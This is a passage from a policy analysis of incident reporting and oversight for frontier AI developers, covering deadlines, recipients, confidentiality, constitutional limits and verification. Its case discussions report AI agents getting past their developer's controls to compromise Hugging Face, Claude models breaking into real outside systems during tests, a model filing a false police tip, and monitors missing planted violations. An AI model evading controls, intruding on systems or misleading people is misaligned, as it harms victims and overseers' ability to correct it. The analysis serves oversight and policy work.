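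| Responsible officer | Head of safety, who signs the report | Same |

The number of changes that nobody read before use rose from 6,600 to 26,000 in a quarter when the models also started working unsupervised for much longer. A report built around the share of code that AI wrote would have looked reassuring, because that share hardly moved. An official should ask which changes people still read, and whether they are the risky ones. The monitor missed six times instead of two, but with only 50 trials the difference could easily be chance, so the official should request a larger test.

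A difference of seven break-ins to none is much harder to attribute to chance. The government would want its own testers to try Tarn 5 before the company releases it. The missing chemical weapons test is the easiest problem to solve, because governments employ chemical weapons specialists and could lend Tarn one before May.

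## Which incidents should be reported, and how quickly?

A quarterly form is too slow for emergencies. If Tarn 5 had broken into a real company's network in the second week of January, officials relying on the form would have heard about it in April. Incident reporting laws therefore require companies to send a notice within days of certain events, but it is difficult to decide which events should count.

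Suppose an AI model called Tarn 5 escapes its test network and enters a hospital's. If it wipes the patient records and someone dies as a result, that is an incident, because the model has done harm. If the records happen to be offline for maintenance, that is a near miss, because only luck prevented the harm. If testers learn in a sealed laboratory that the model could wipe a hospital's records, they have discovered a dangerous capability, but nothing has happened to anyone.

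A government would want to do much the same things in each case: warn hospitals, have its own testers examine the model, and find out whether other companies' models can do the same thing. But if a law covers only harm, notice is required when it is least useful, because the hospital already knows. If the law covers every dangerous discovery, companies would be filing notices all the time, because they test models in order to find dangerous abilities.

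The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system has led to harm, and an "AI hazard" as one in which it plausibly could. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, has proposed a hub that would collect reports of both, including evidence of dangerous abilities.

### Definitions and deadlines

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | To whom |
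|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Theft of weights or loss of control, if it injures or kills someone; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same list | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
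| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including deaths, damage to critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office |
| FRONTIER bill, July 2026 version | California's list, without the requirement of injury or death | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new under secretary of commerce; in the 24-hour cases, law enforcement |
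| Moran's bill | Attempts to evade control or steal weights, dangerous abilities, near misses | 7 days; sooner if serious harm is imminent or under way | Secretary of Commerce |

Illinois has also legislated on incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

California's injury condition excludes many incidents. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell the state unless somebody got hurt. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) fixes this and makes any loss of control of a frontier model reportable. But it doesn't define loss of control, and companies will disagree about whether the term covers a model that leaves a badly built test environment through access its developer left open.

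Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers far more. The bill went to a House committee on 25 June with Moran, a Republican, as its only sponsor (LegiScan, 2026). It would require companies to report near misses, which it defines as cases where serious harm was reasonably likely and "was prevented only because of circumstances unrelated to" the company's own safeguards, such as a user's incompetence or luck. Under that test, Tarn would have to report the hospital incident, because the records happened to be offline, but might not have to if its own monitor had cut the model's connection in time.

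Moran's bill would also require companies to report some dangerous discoveries, including abilities that could materially help someone attack important software, make a chemical or biological weapon, or automate AI research. Under the bill, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have had seven days to report the cryptographic weaknesses they voluntarily disclosed to the government.

Reporting deadlines work poorly for dangerous abilities, though. Unlike a break-in, which happens on a particular day, a model's hacking ability improves over months of training, so someone has to pick the day it became dangerous. The clause on AI research also applies only if the model shows the ability "when unprompted", which leaves out most of the research that models do, because people prompt it. Companies should report abilities mainly in routine reports and send a separate notice quickly if an ability jumps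 suddenly.

### What American law requires today

Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no federal law that generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour when they discover it (*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Reuters explainer, September). Older laws apply in particular circumstances. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads customers about the safety of its products.

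Those laws protect investors, people whose data could be exposed, and consumers. A company that catches its model deceiving testers may have harmed none of them, and Merken and Scarcella conclude that it may have no clear duty to tell the public. They mention California's rules on publishing risk assessments but leave out its duty to report incidents. That duty would hardly change their conclusion, because the reports are confidential and deception counts as a reportable incident only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

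Nobody outside the state government yet knows how often companies have used the California system. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual report to the legislature on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A total of zero would be weak evidence of safety, as the main events of 2026 suggest.

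### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

In July, AI agents run by OpenAI got past the company's internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face published an account of the incident, and OpenAI published its own five days later, around the time the FRONTIER bill appeared on 23 July.

OpenAI probably did not have to report the incident to California. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage fell far short of the billion dollars that counts as catastrophic. The only remaining ground for a report would be that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Getting past controls may or may not involve deception, and OpenAI's lawyers would have been the first to decide whether it did here. If they had concluded that the incident was reportable, OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency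 Services.

New York's law was not yet in force, and its 72-hour reporting deadline would apply only to much the same list of events. The EU Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it probably owed the AI Office a report, though it could have disputed whether the duty covers agents it was only using internally.

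The incident would more clearly have been reportable under the FRONTIER bill, because agents that get past their developer's controls and attack another company are a very clear case of lost control. If OpenAI learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face published, the bill's 72-hour deadline would have passed two days before OpenAI gave its own account. If OpenAI knew earlier, the deadline would have been earlier too. Moran's bill would have treated the incident as an attempt to circumvent safeguards and gain unauthorised access, and required a report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days.

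In this case the victim discovered the attack and had strong reasons to disclose it. Other victims may be less able to detect an attack, or more embarrassed to disclose one. California's system and the July FRONTIER bill also let members of the public report incidents, so a victim need not wait for the developer to do so. However, no rule in the table requires the developer to tell the victim.

### The intrusions by Claude models

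Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to conceal anything.

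That last finding affects whether California's law required a report. Without deception, injury or catastrophic damage, the intrusions fit none of the law's categories, so Anthropic probably did not have to report them to the state. Under the EU Code, which Anthropic has also signed, they appear to be serious cybersecurity breaches, which must be reported within five days.

The American bills are harder to apply here than in the OpenAI case. A mistake by Anthropic had let the models out of their test environment, and they were attacking computers because their testers had asked them to. A company could argue that it never lost control of a model that followed its instructions, though this distinction would matter very little to the owner of a compromised system. Moran's bill also exempts behaviour that an evaluation was designed to produce, if the model is not in production use and the behaviour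 does not suggest that it would act similarly in production. But Anthropic would have struggled to use this exemption after finding that its models had been reckless about whether their targets were real, and the models' hacking ability might have been reportable anyway.

Timing depends on when Anthropic discovered each incident. If it had known about all four by 30 July, reports would have been due on these dates:

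- FRONTIER bill: 2 August
- EU Code: 4 August
- Moran's bill: 6 August
- California, if the incidents had qualified: 14 August

The last public disclosure came 41 days after the first, which is longer than any of these deadlines allows. But Anthropic may have discovered the fourth incident only in September, in which case a prompt report could still have met every deadline. A company that searches its old logs will keep finding past incidents, and its disclosures will look slow if they are timed from the incident rather than from its discovery. Merken and Scarcella mention that outside researchers have since identified further incidents allegedly linked to OpenAI's agents. It would be perverse to treat a company worse for finding its own incidents than for leaving the search to outsiders.

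In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups said that AI companies had not been fully open about cases in which they lost control of unreleased models.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, and the police learned about it roughly two months later. On 9 October Anthropic reported publicly, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its models had taken unintended actions on several real websites. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

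No law now in force in the United States would have required a report. The tip hurt nobody, so it was not a critical safety incident under California law, and it was not serious enough to require a report under the EU Code. Haiku 4.5 may well be too small to reach the FRONTIER bill's compute threshold, and Moran's bill would have applied only if the Secretary of Commerce had designated the model as covered.

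| If the rule had been in force | Hugging Face | Claude intrusions | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably no report | Probably no report | No report |
| New York | Probably no report | Probably no report | No report |
| EU Code | Probably, within 5 days | Probably, within 5 days | No report |
| FRONTIER bill, July version | Yes, within 72 hours | Arguable | Probably no report |
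| Moran's bill | Yes, within 7 days | Probably, within 7 days | Only if the Secretary had designated the model |

A national authority doesn't need to know about one spam tip, but the Philadelphia police do, because a false lead in a murder case can waste detectives' time or lead them to suspect an innocent person. A simple duty to tell the affected party would have served the police better than a report to the federal government.

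The case also shows that a reporting deadline does little when nobody notices the incident. All the American deadlines run from when the company discovers the incident or has reason to believe it happened. If detection takes 60 days, officials hear by day 75 under a 15-day deadline and by day 63 under a 72-hour one, so cutting the deadline by four-fifths shortens the total delay by only 16 per cent. The EU Code does more about detection. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with AI risk, signatories must look for incidents in news reports and research papers and give users and third parties a way to report them. A duty to review logs of what models do on the internet would probably have helped more in Philadelphia than any of the deadlines.

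### Too many reports or too few

The Frontier Model Forum, the frontier companies' trade body, opposes broad definitions of a reportable incident. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that such definitions would produce so many reports that officials could not pick out the serious ones, and that companies would interpret vague terms differently.

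This could happen under Moran's bill, which covers any behaviour "expressing that the model is attempting to" get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access to a tool. Suppose a company's agents do a million tasks a day and one in 100,000 includes such an attempt, usually something trivial like trying to open a folder the agent was not supposed to. That one company would file ten reports a day, or 3,650 a year. At two hours each, they would occupy about four officials full time. A government could afford four officials, but they would have to pick out an incident as serious as the Hugging Face one from thousands of mostly trivial reports.

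The Forum proposes leaving near misses and early warnings to voluntary exchange rather than compulsory reporting. Its members, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, have shared information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous abilities since March 2025, and the Forum says this has led to concrete improvements in their security. But in May 2026 it was still exploring how to share information with governments. Companies also have the least reason to volunteer the near misses that matter most, and those giving this advice would themselves be subject to compulsory reporting.

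It is better to divide the reports by severity. A company could report immediately if its model entered someone else's system, if someone stole its weights, or if only luck prevented serious harm. It could count the trivial attempts and include the total in its quarterly report, where officials would notice a rise from 3,650 to 30,000. The Secretary of Commerce could write most of this into the guidelines for Moran's bill, which directs the Secretary to minimise ambiguity and unnecessary burden.

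The Forum also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume the company has already found the cause. A rule that required a full explanation in three days would have this problem, but no rule in the table requires one. Under the FRONTIER bill, the first report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and anything the under secretary adds by regulation, and the company can amend it later. Moran's bill requires only what the company knows at the time, with supplements to follow. In Europe, companies send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute.

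A 72-hour deadline is reasonable for most serious incidents if the first notice can be brief, but an attack still under way needs a shorter deadline. California and the FRONTIER bill reserve their 24-hour deadline for imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, which would not cover an agent breaking into one company's network after another. Moran's bill has a better test, requiring faster reports of any "imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm".

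### Should reporting protect the company that reports?

Companies can also avoid reporting by not looking. Let c be the cost of a thorough search for incidents, p the chance that there is one to find, and F the cost to the company of reporting it, in lawsuits, penalties and bad publicity. If the company doesn't search, the incident comes to light anyway with probability s and costs it L. Searching is cheaper if

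c + pF < psL.

In an invented example, c is $1 million, p is 10 per cent, F is $20 million, s is 30 per cent and L is $60 million. Searching costs the company $3 million on average and not searching costs $1.8 million, so it has a financial reason not to search its logs. If the law protects companies that report and F falls to $5 million, searching costs $1.5 million, which is less than not searching. If auditors and whistleblowers instead raise s to 60 per cent, not searching costs $3.6 million, which is more than searching even without the legal protection.

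Companies don't decide on this basis alone, and Anthropic disclosed its intrusions when American law probably didn't require it to. But the calculation shows why large penalties for the incidents themselves can backfire if they fall mainly on companies that report, so penalties should fall on concealment. A report that is 30 days late could cost a company up to $60 million under Moran's bill and $30 million under the FRONTIER bill, because both count each day as a new violation. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a frontier developer.

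Moran's bill offers the most protection to companies that report. Nobody could use a company's report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the company in a civil, criminal or administrative case. Governments could not use the information to take enforcement action against the company, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. The company could still be held liable for the incident on evidence from other sources. American pilots get similar protection when they promptly report their own mistakes.

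Without this protection, the developer might write a much vaguer report or never discover the incident. Victims may still object, with some reason, that it protects the wrong party, since a small business whose network an AI agent has wrecked may have no useful logs, while the developer's report explains exactly what happened. The original logs should remain available to a court, because the company did not create them solely for the report.

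A more serious problem is that the bill also forbids governments to use the information "to regulate" the company. Officials could still act to prevent a risk to public safety, but even a company that had reported many intrusions could argue that a permanent new rule about its test networks is regulation. If that argument succeeded, it would defeat much of the purpose of reporting. Congress could delete "to regulate" and keep the protection against lawsuits and fines. It could also limit that protection to prompt, honest reports, which the bill does not expressly do.

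Such protection is compatible with strict liability for the harm itself. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. With both rules in place, Hugging Face could use evidence from its own systems to sue OpenAI, and OpenAI would have no reason to fear that reporting the incident to the government would make it lose the case.

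## Who should receive the reports, and what should stay confidential?

How much a company risks by reporting also depends on who reads the report. California sends incident reports to its emergency services office. New York has chosen its financial regulator to receive them, and the EU has chosen a department of the European Commission. The July FRONTIER bill would send them to a commerce official. Anthropic and OpenAI took alarming news about cryptography to CAISI and the NSA.

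### Five possible recipients

None of the five likely candidates does well on all the criteria that Kolt and colleagues set for a recipient.

| Recipient | Technical skill | Security | Independence | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Disasters and some cybersecurity | Below that of classified federal systems | Answers to the governor, not to Washington | Receives reports; the attorney general seeks penalties |
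| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | New to AI; the department supervises banks' cybersecurity | Used to confidential bank records | Answers to the governor, not to Washington | Can consider further reporting rules; the law carries fines |
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Already tests frontier models | Can work with classified agencies | Its department also promotes American business | Depends on companies' consent |
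| NSA | Excellent on codes and hacking, not on biology | The best of the five | May want to use the weaknesses it hears about | No general power over AI companies |
| EU AI Office | Specialises in AI models | Bound by law to protect trade secrets | Outside American politics, but the Commission also promotes European AI | Can demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines |

California's choice makes sense in an emergency, because the office can reach hospitals and power companies quickly. It makes less sense for the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, which go to the same office, because evaluating them requires an understanding of how companies monitor AI models.

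New York is trying to acquire that expertise. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's signing message, in which she promised a new office to receive the reports. In November 2026 she launched a research centre at Binghamton University. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the centre's funding at $55 million, and Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026) reports that it will test AI systems independently. But its researchers can help interpret confidential reports only if the state gives them access.

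Kolt and colleagues suggest sending cybersecurity reports to cybersecurity specialists and biological ones to biosecurity specialists. But a company would then have to classify its own discovery, which can be difficult. OpenAI's "step change" in mathematics belonged to neither field until someone connected it to encryption. It would be simpler for companies to send everything to CAISI, which would forward each item to the agency that needs it. Congress could give CAISI the legal authority it lacks. Making CAISI independent would be harder, since the administration reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its assessments.

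A body outside the government might be more independent. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry. Finra is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, and the brokers pay for it. But Finra has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can antagonise one without putting much of its budget at risk. An AI equivalent funded the same way would depend on about five laboratories, each paying perhaps a fifth of the budget.

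### Who should see what?

Kolt and colleagues would share development details only with the government, but share information about risks and safeguards with contributing developers and with independent experts from universities and non-profits. If a model broke into a hospital's network, other contributing developers would learn what the model did but not its architecture, training data or compute. The experts would need their own secure systems and would advise officials on what information to ask for.

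Applied to the quarterly report from the invented Tarn Laboratories, the scheme would work roughly like this:

| Item in Tarn's report | Category | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn 6 will start training in June | Development | Government only |
| Autonomous AI uses 31% of research computing | Development | Government only |
| Tarn 5 broke into the test network in 7 of 20 attempts | Risks | Government, contributing developers and experts |
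| The monitor missed 6 of 50 planted violations | Mitigations | Government, contributing developers and experts |
| Security would probably not stop a state intelligence service | Mitigations | Government, contributing developers and experts |

The last item should not go to Tarn's competitors. Yet Kolt and colleagues would share information about cybersecurity safeguards, including access controls, staff screening and backup procedures, which together describe how a company guards its weights. They would also share evidence that a model can compromise cryptographic systems, so every participating developer and expert would have received the findings that Anthropic and OpenAI kept quiet.

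Kolt and colleagues admit that their categories overlap, since a technique for controlling a model may also make it useful, and they do not draw a precise line. They suggest that companies could disclose the most dangerous abilities to only some government agencies. For everyone else, it would be better to base disclosure on what a reader could do with the information. Anything that helps an attacker should stay with a few officials, at least until someone has fixed the weakness. Tarn could still tell its competitors that its monitor tends to miss violations spread over several days, so they can check their own monitors.

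To protect reputations, Kolt and colleagues would remove the company's name from some of the reports shared with developers and experts, but not from the government's copies. This will do little to conceal the company's identity while there are only about five frontier labs. A rival reading an anonymous report knows that it did not write it, which leaves four candidates, and the tests described may reveal which one did. Anonymity works better in published annual totals.

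### Sharing reports among the states

New York's reports will be confidential, but the models they describe are used in every other state. Narayan proposes that New York share the reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which would not require a new law. He gives the example of the Hugging Face intrusion, in which most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. Another state could not have learned about the danger by testing OpenAI's products.

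The obvious drawback is that more people could leak the reports. Suppose that any state office holding copies has a 3 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year. If ten offices hold them, and the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26%.

A shared platform reduces this risk if officials read a single copy without downloading it, though every new account gives attackers another password to steal. Other states have a strong reason to see incident reports, which may concern their own hospitals and power companies, but little reason to see how Tarn protects its weights.

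### Should federal law replace the state laws?

Companies would prefer to file one report in Washington instead of a different one in every state. The discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have brought them much closer to this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The draft would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, in the words of a document from Trahan's office, and state attorneys general would have helped enforce the federal version.

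Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the minimum set by the states into a maximum. Industry and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner. The federal bills now under discussion would leave stronger state laws in place. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws does not override them without further action by agencies or courts.

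The complaint about fifty different systems is weak so far. New York copied much of California's text, and CSIS finds the same core elements in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded in February that developers did not yet face the substantial extra burden that supporters of federal preemption had predicted. The states have also prepared for a federal law. All three let a company meet some of its state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

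The federal government is still the better main recipient, because it has the testers and the intelligence agencies. But a president can stop enforcing a law or appoint officials who ignore the reports. If Congress had abolished the state duties by then, nobody would be collecting reports. Congress could instead create a single federal form and have CAISI send the states the parts they need. The state duties would be suspended while the federal system operated and take effect again if it lapsed. This would add very little work for companies, although state definitions might diverge and Congress might then have to settle the differences.

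### Will spies steal the reports?

A collection of every frontier company's plans and weaknesses would interest any foreign intelligence service, and the US government has failed to protect a similar collection before. American chemical plants used to file their security plans through the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a website run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In January 2024 an attacker got into the website through a flaw in remote-access equipment made by Ivanti. Days earlier, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same equipment.

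The attacker may have had access to plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments, along with personal details of people the government had vetted for terrorist links. CISA found no evidence that anyone had copied the data, which it had encrypted with keys the attacker could not reach. It notified the plants in June, five months after the attack. The law behind the programme had expired in July 2023, so the government was still storing the plans half a year after losing the power to demand them.

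This is a worrying precedent, because part of CISA's job is to advise others on how to avoid such attacks. Supporters of reporting can reply that companies are already targets, and that a thief who can break into Tarn will find much more there than its quarterly report contains. That is only partly reassuring, because one successful attack on the government could expose five companies' reports at once.

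The better reply is that the reports can leave out the things most worth stealing. No official needs a copy of the weights, the source code or the training data. The one line in Tarn's report that would really help a spy is the admission that the company's security would probably not stop a state intelligence service. Tarn could show that assessment to inspectors on its own premises instead of sending it. For everything else, the chemical case suggests encrypting the reports, deleting them once they are out of date, and telling companies about a breach within days.

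### Can the government make companies speak?

The First and Fifth Amendments to the US Constitution limit compulsory disclosure. The First restricts the government's power to make people speak, and the Fifth forbids the government to take private property without compensation.

Courts apply three main tests to compelled speech. Strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, requires the government to have a compelling interest and a rule that fits it closely. Intermediate scrutiny requires a substantial interest and a rule that directly advances it without reaching much further than necessary. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, and Ohio wanted him to add that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court sided with Ohio on this point, holding that a state may require businesses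 to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed the limits of that test. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free and low-cost state services that included abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject.

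In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit supporting California in a later case, explains that the court treated a company's existing rules as facts about its service, but its views on whether and how to moderate controversial speech as opinions. The reports went to the state attorney general, who published them, so having companies report to an official does not by itself make a law constitutional.

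Most of Tarn's report is clearly factual. The question most open to challenge is "Why we think internal use is safe", because answering it requires a judgement, and a company could argue that AI safety is now a political controversy. The government would reply that it is asking for an engineering judgement about the company's own equipment.

The closest precedent, the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), favours the government. Drug makers challenged an Oregon law that makes them report the costs, profits and reasons behind large price increases. The state publishes the reports but normally leaves out trade secrets. The court treated the reports as commercial speech and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* reads the decision as reserving strict scrutiny for reporting laws that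 compel political or ideological statements. One judge dissented on the requirement to explain pricing decisions, the part most like Tarn's safety question.

However, *Stolfi* concerned drugs that were already on the market, whereas Tarn 6 is not for sale and some internal models never will be. A company could argue that reports about such models are not commercial speech. It would probably lose, given how much unpublished information governments already collect in tax returns and accident reports, but courts have not settled the point.

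The Supreme Court may also change the rules. On 22 June 2026 it asked the federal government for its views on the drug makers' appeal, a request the Court makes in only about a dozen cases a term, according to *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026). The drug makers' association, PhRMA (2026), argues that under *Stolfi* a government can compel almost any disclosure by calling it "transparency", and that others are already using the decision to demand secrets from emerging industries. Legislators can answer this objection by stating in the reporting law which danger each question is meant to reveal.

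### Can it make them hand over secrets?

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned data that pesticide makers had given the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court decided that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that a company's claim depends on what confidentiality it could reasonably expect when it submitted them. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking that required compensation. After 1978 the law specified how the agency could use and disclose the data, and a company that chose to submit data knowing those terms had no such claim.

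In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients and let the state publish the lists if it thought this might improve public health. The companies had spent heavily on keeping their recipes secret, and publication would have destroyed the recipes' value as trade secrets without compensating the companies.

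Confidential reporting avoids most of this problem because a secret keeps its commercial value if competitors never see it. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, makes the same point about laws that send disclosures to regulators and limit their release. California's SB 53 also lets companies remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. Companies may abuse such exemptions. By May 2020, drug makers had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in the 1,112 reports they filed under Oregon's law, more than four per report. SB 53 partly addresses this risk by requiring companies to justify their redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

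### Where xAI's case stands

The most important AI case so far concerns public disclosure. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. A district judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he applied intermediate scrutiny to the speech claim and found the trade-secret claim too abstract. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their own quite general summaries, which did not help xAI's case.

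Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. California's training-data law remains in force. The appeal is only about whether to suspend it while the case continues, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI on free speech could threaten the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten them less.

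Confidential reporting might survive even if California loses. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology says that xAI distinguishes the "government reporting requirement" in *Stolfi*, an Oregon case, from the public disclosure required by California's AB 2013. A court that accepted this distinction could strike down the public summaries and leave reports to officials in place. But xAI is not defending such reports. It filed a brief in the drug makers' appeal of the Oregon case, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket, where the case is now called *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026).

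### Could officials misuse what they learn?

An official who knows that Tarn 6 will finish training in September could tip off an investor, or a friend at a competing laboratory. The government could also use a candid report against a company that had displeased it, for example by citing a skipped test as a reason to cancel a contract. And the armed forces would learn from a report on the country's best hacking model which one to ask for. The Defense Production Act already lets the president make companies put government orders first, so the government could claim a model before the public knew it existed.

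A federal employee who discloses a trade secret without authority commits a crime, and can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. But this does nothing about an official who uses the secret without disclosing it. Anderljung and colleagues advise collecting little information and sharing it narrowly, which would give fewer officials the chance to misuse it. Moran's bill would restrict the use of incident reports in enforcement. Congress could also ban anyone who reads the reports from owning shares in AI companies, and require them to wait before working for one.

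A government may set aside even a strict confidentiality law in an emergency. American census answers are confidential, but Congress suspended that protection in 1942, and the following year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. A government that feared losing a war might treat AI companies' reports the same way. But officials can already demand the information directly from the companies, so refusing to pass a reporting law would not remove the danger.

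Outside supervision would at least make abuse harder to hide, but giving more people the reports would make them easier to steal. The recipient should therefore keep a log of who read each report and what the government did as a result. An inspector general or a congressional committee could examine the log and ask to see a report only when an entry looked wrong.

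## How can a government tell whether the reports are true?

All the information in Tarn's quarterly report comes from Tarn, and the report could mislead an official in three ways. It would be false if Tarn's monitor missed 16 of the 50 planted violations rather than the 6 it reported. It would be incomplete if Tarn ran the test twice and left out the worse result. Or Tarn may have reported everything honestly but planted only violations of a type its monitor is good at catching. In that case Tarn wouldn't know how bad its monitor is, so it couldn't tell the official.

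Anthropic's search for intrusions by its models shows how easily a developer can be wrong about its own models' behavior. The company based its 30 July disclosure of three intrusions on a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of a model's actions. Anthropic later explained that the scan had missed some transcripts of models with internet access. Its staff came across these in August while collecting records to share with METR, and found a fourth intrusion, from January. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious. If a law had required Anthropic to disclose every intrusion it knew about on 30 July, its report would have been honest but would have omitted the fourth intrusion.

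No single check deals with all three problems.

| Check | False report | Incomplete report | Developer does not know the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Discourage it, if exposure is likely | Discourage it, if the law defines a complete report | No help |
| Whistleblower protection | Good | Good | Helps only if some employees know better than their managers |
| Independent audit | Good, if the auditor sees the original records | Depends on the auditor's access | Can show that the evidence is too weak |
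| Government testing | Good, but only for a model's abilities | Good, but only for a model's abilities | Can find abilities the company missed |
| Evaluators inside the company | Good | Good | Fairly good |
| Chip and electricity records | Good, but only for compute | Can point to an unreported training run | No help |

### Penalties and whistleblowers

California relies on enforcement after the fact. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can sue, but no official has the job of routinely looking for false statements, so someone has to suspect one first. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney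 general's own suspicions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* is more favourable to the law, but it also says that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

If a company thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of being caught filing a false report, California's maximum penalty of $1 million amounts to an expected penalty of at most $100,000. That is less than a thousandth of the $140 million in chip time behind a frontier model. Personal liability is probably a better deterrent. Anyone who knowingly lies to a US federal agency about a matter within its jurisdiction risks up to five years in prison, and this already applies to what companies tell CAISI voluntarily. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed American companies have also had to certify their financial reports personally. Requiring executives to certify safety reports in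 the same way would give them a reason to ask their staff what the draft leaves out.

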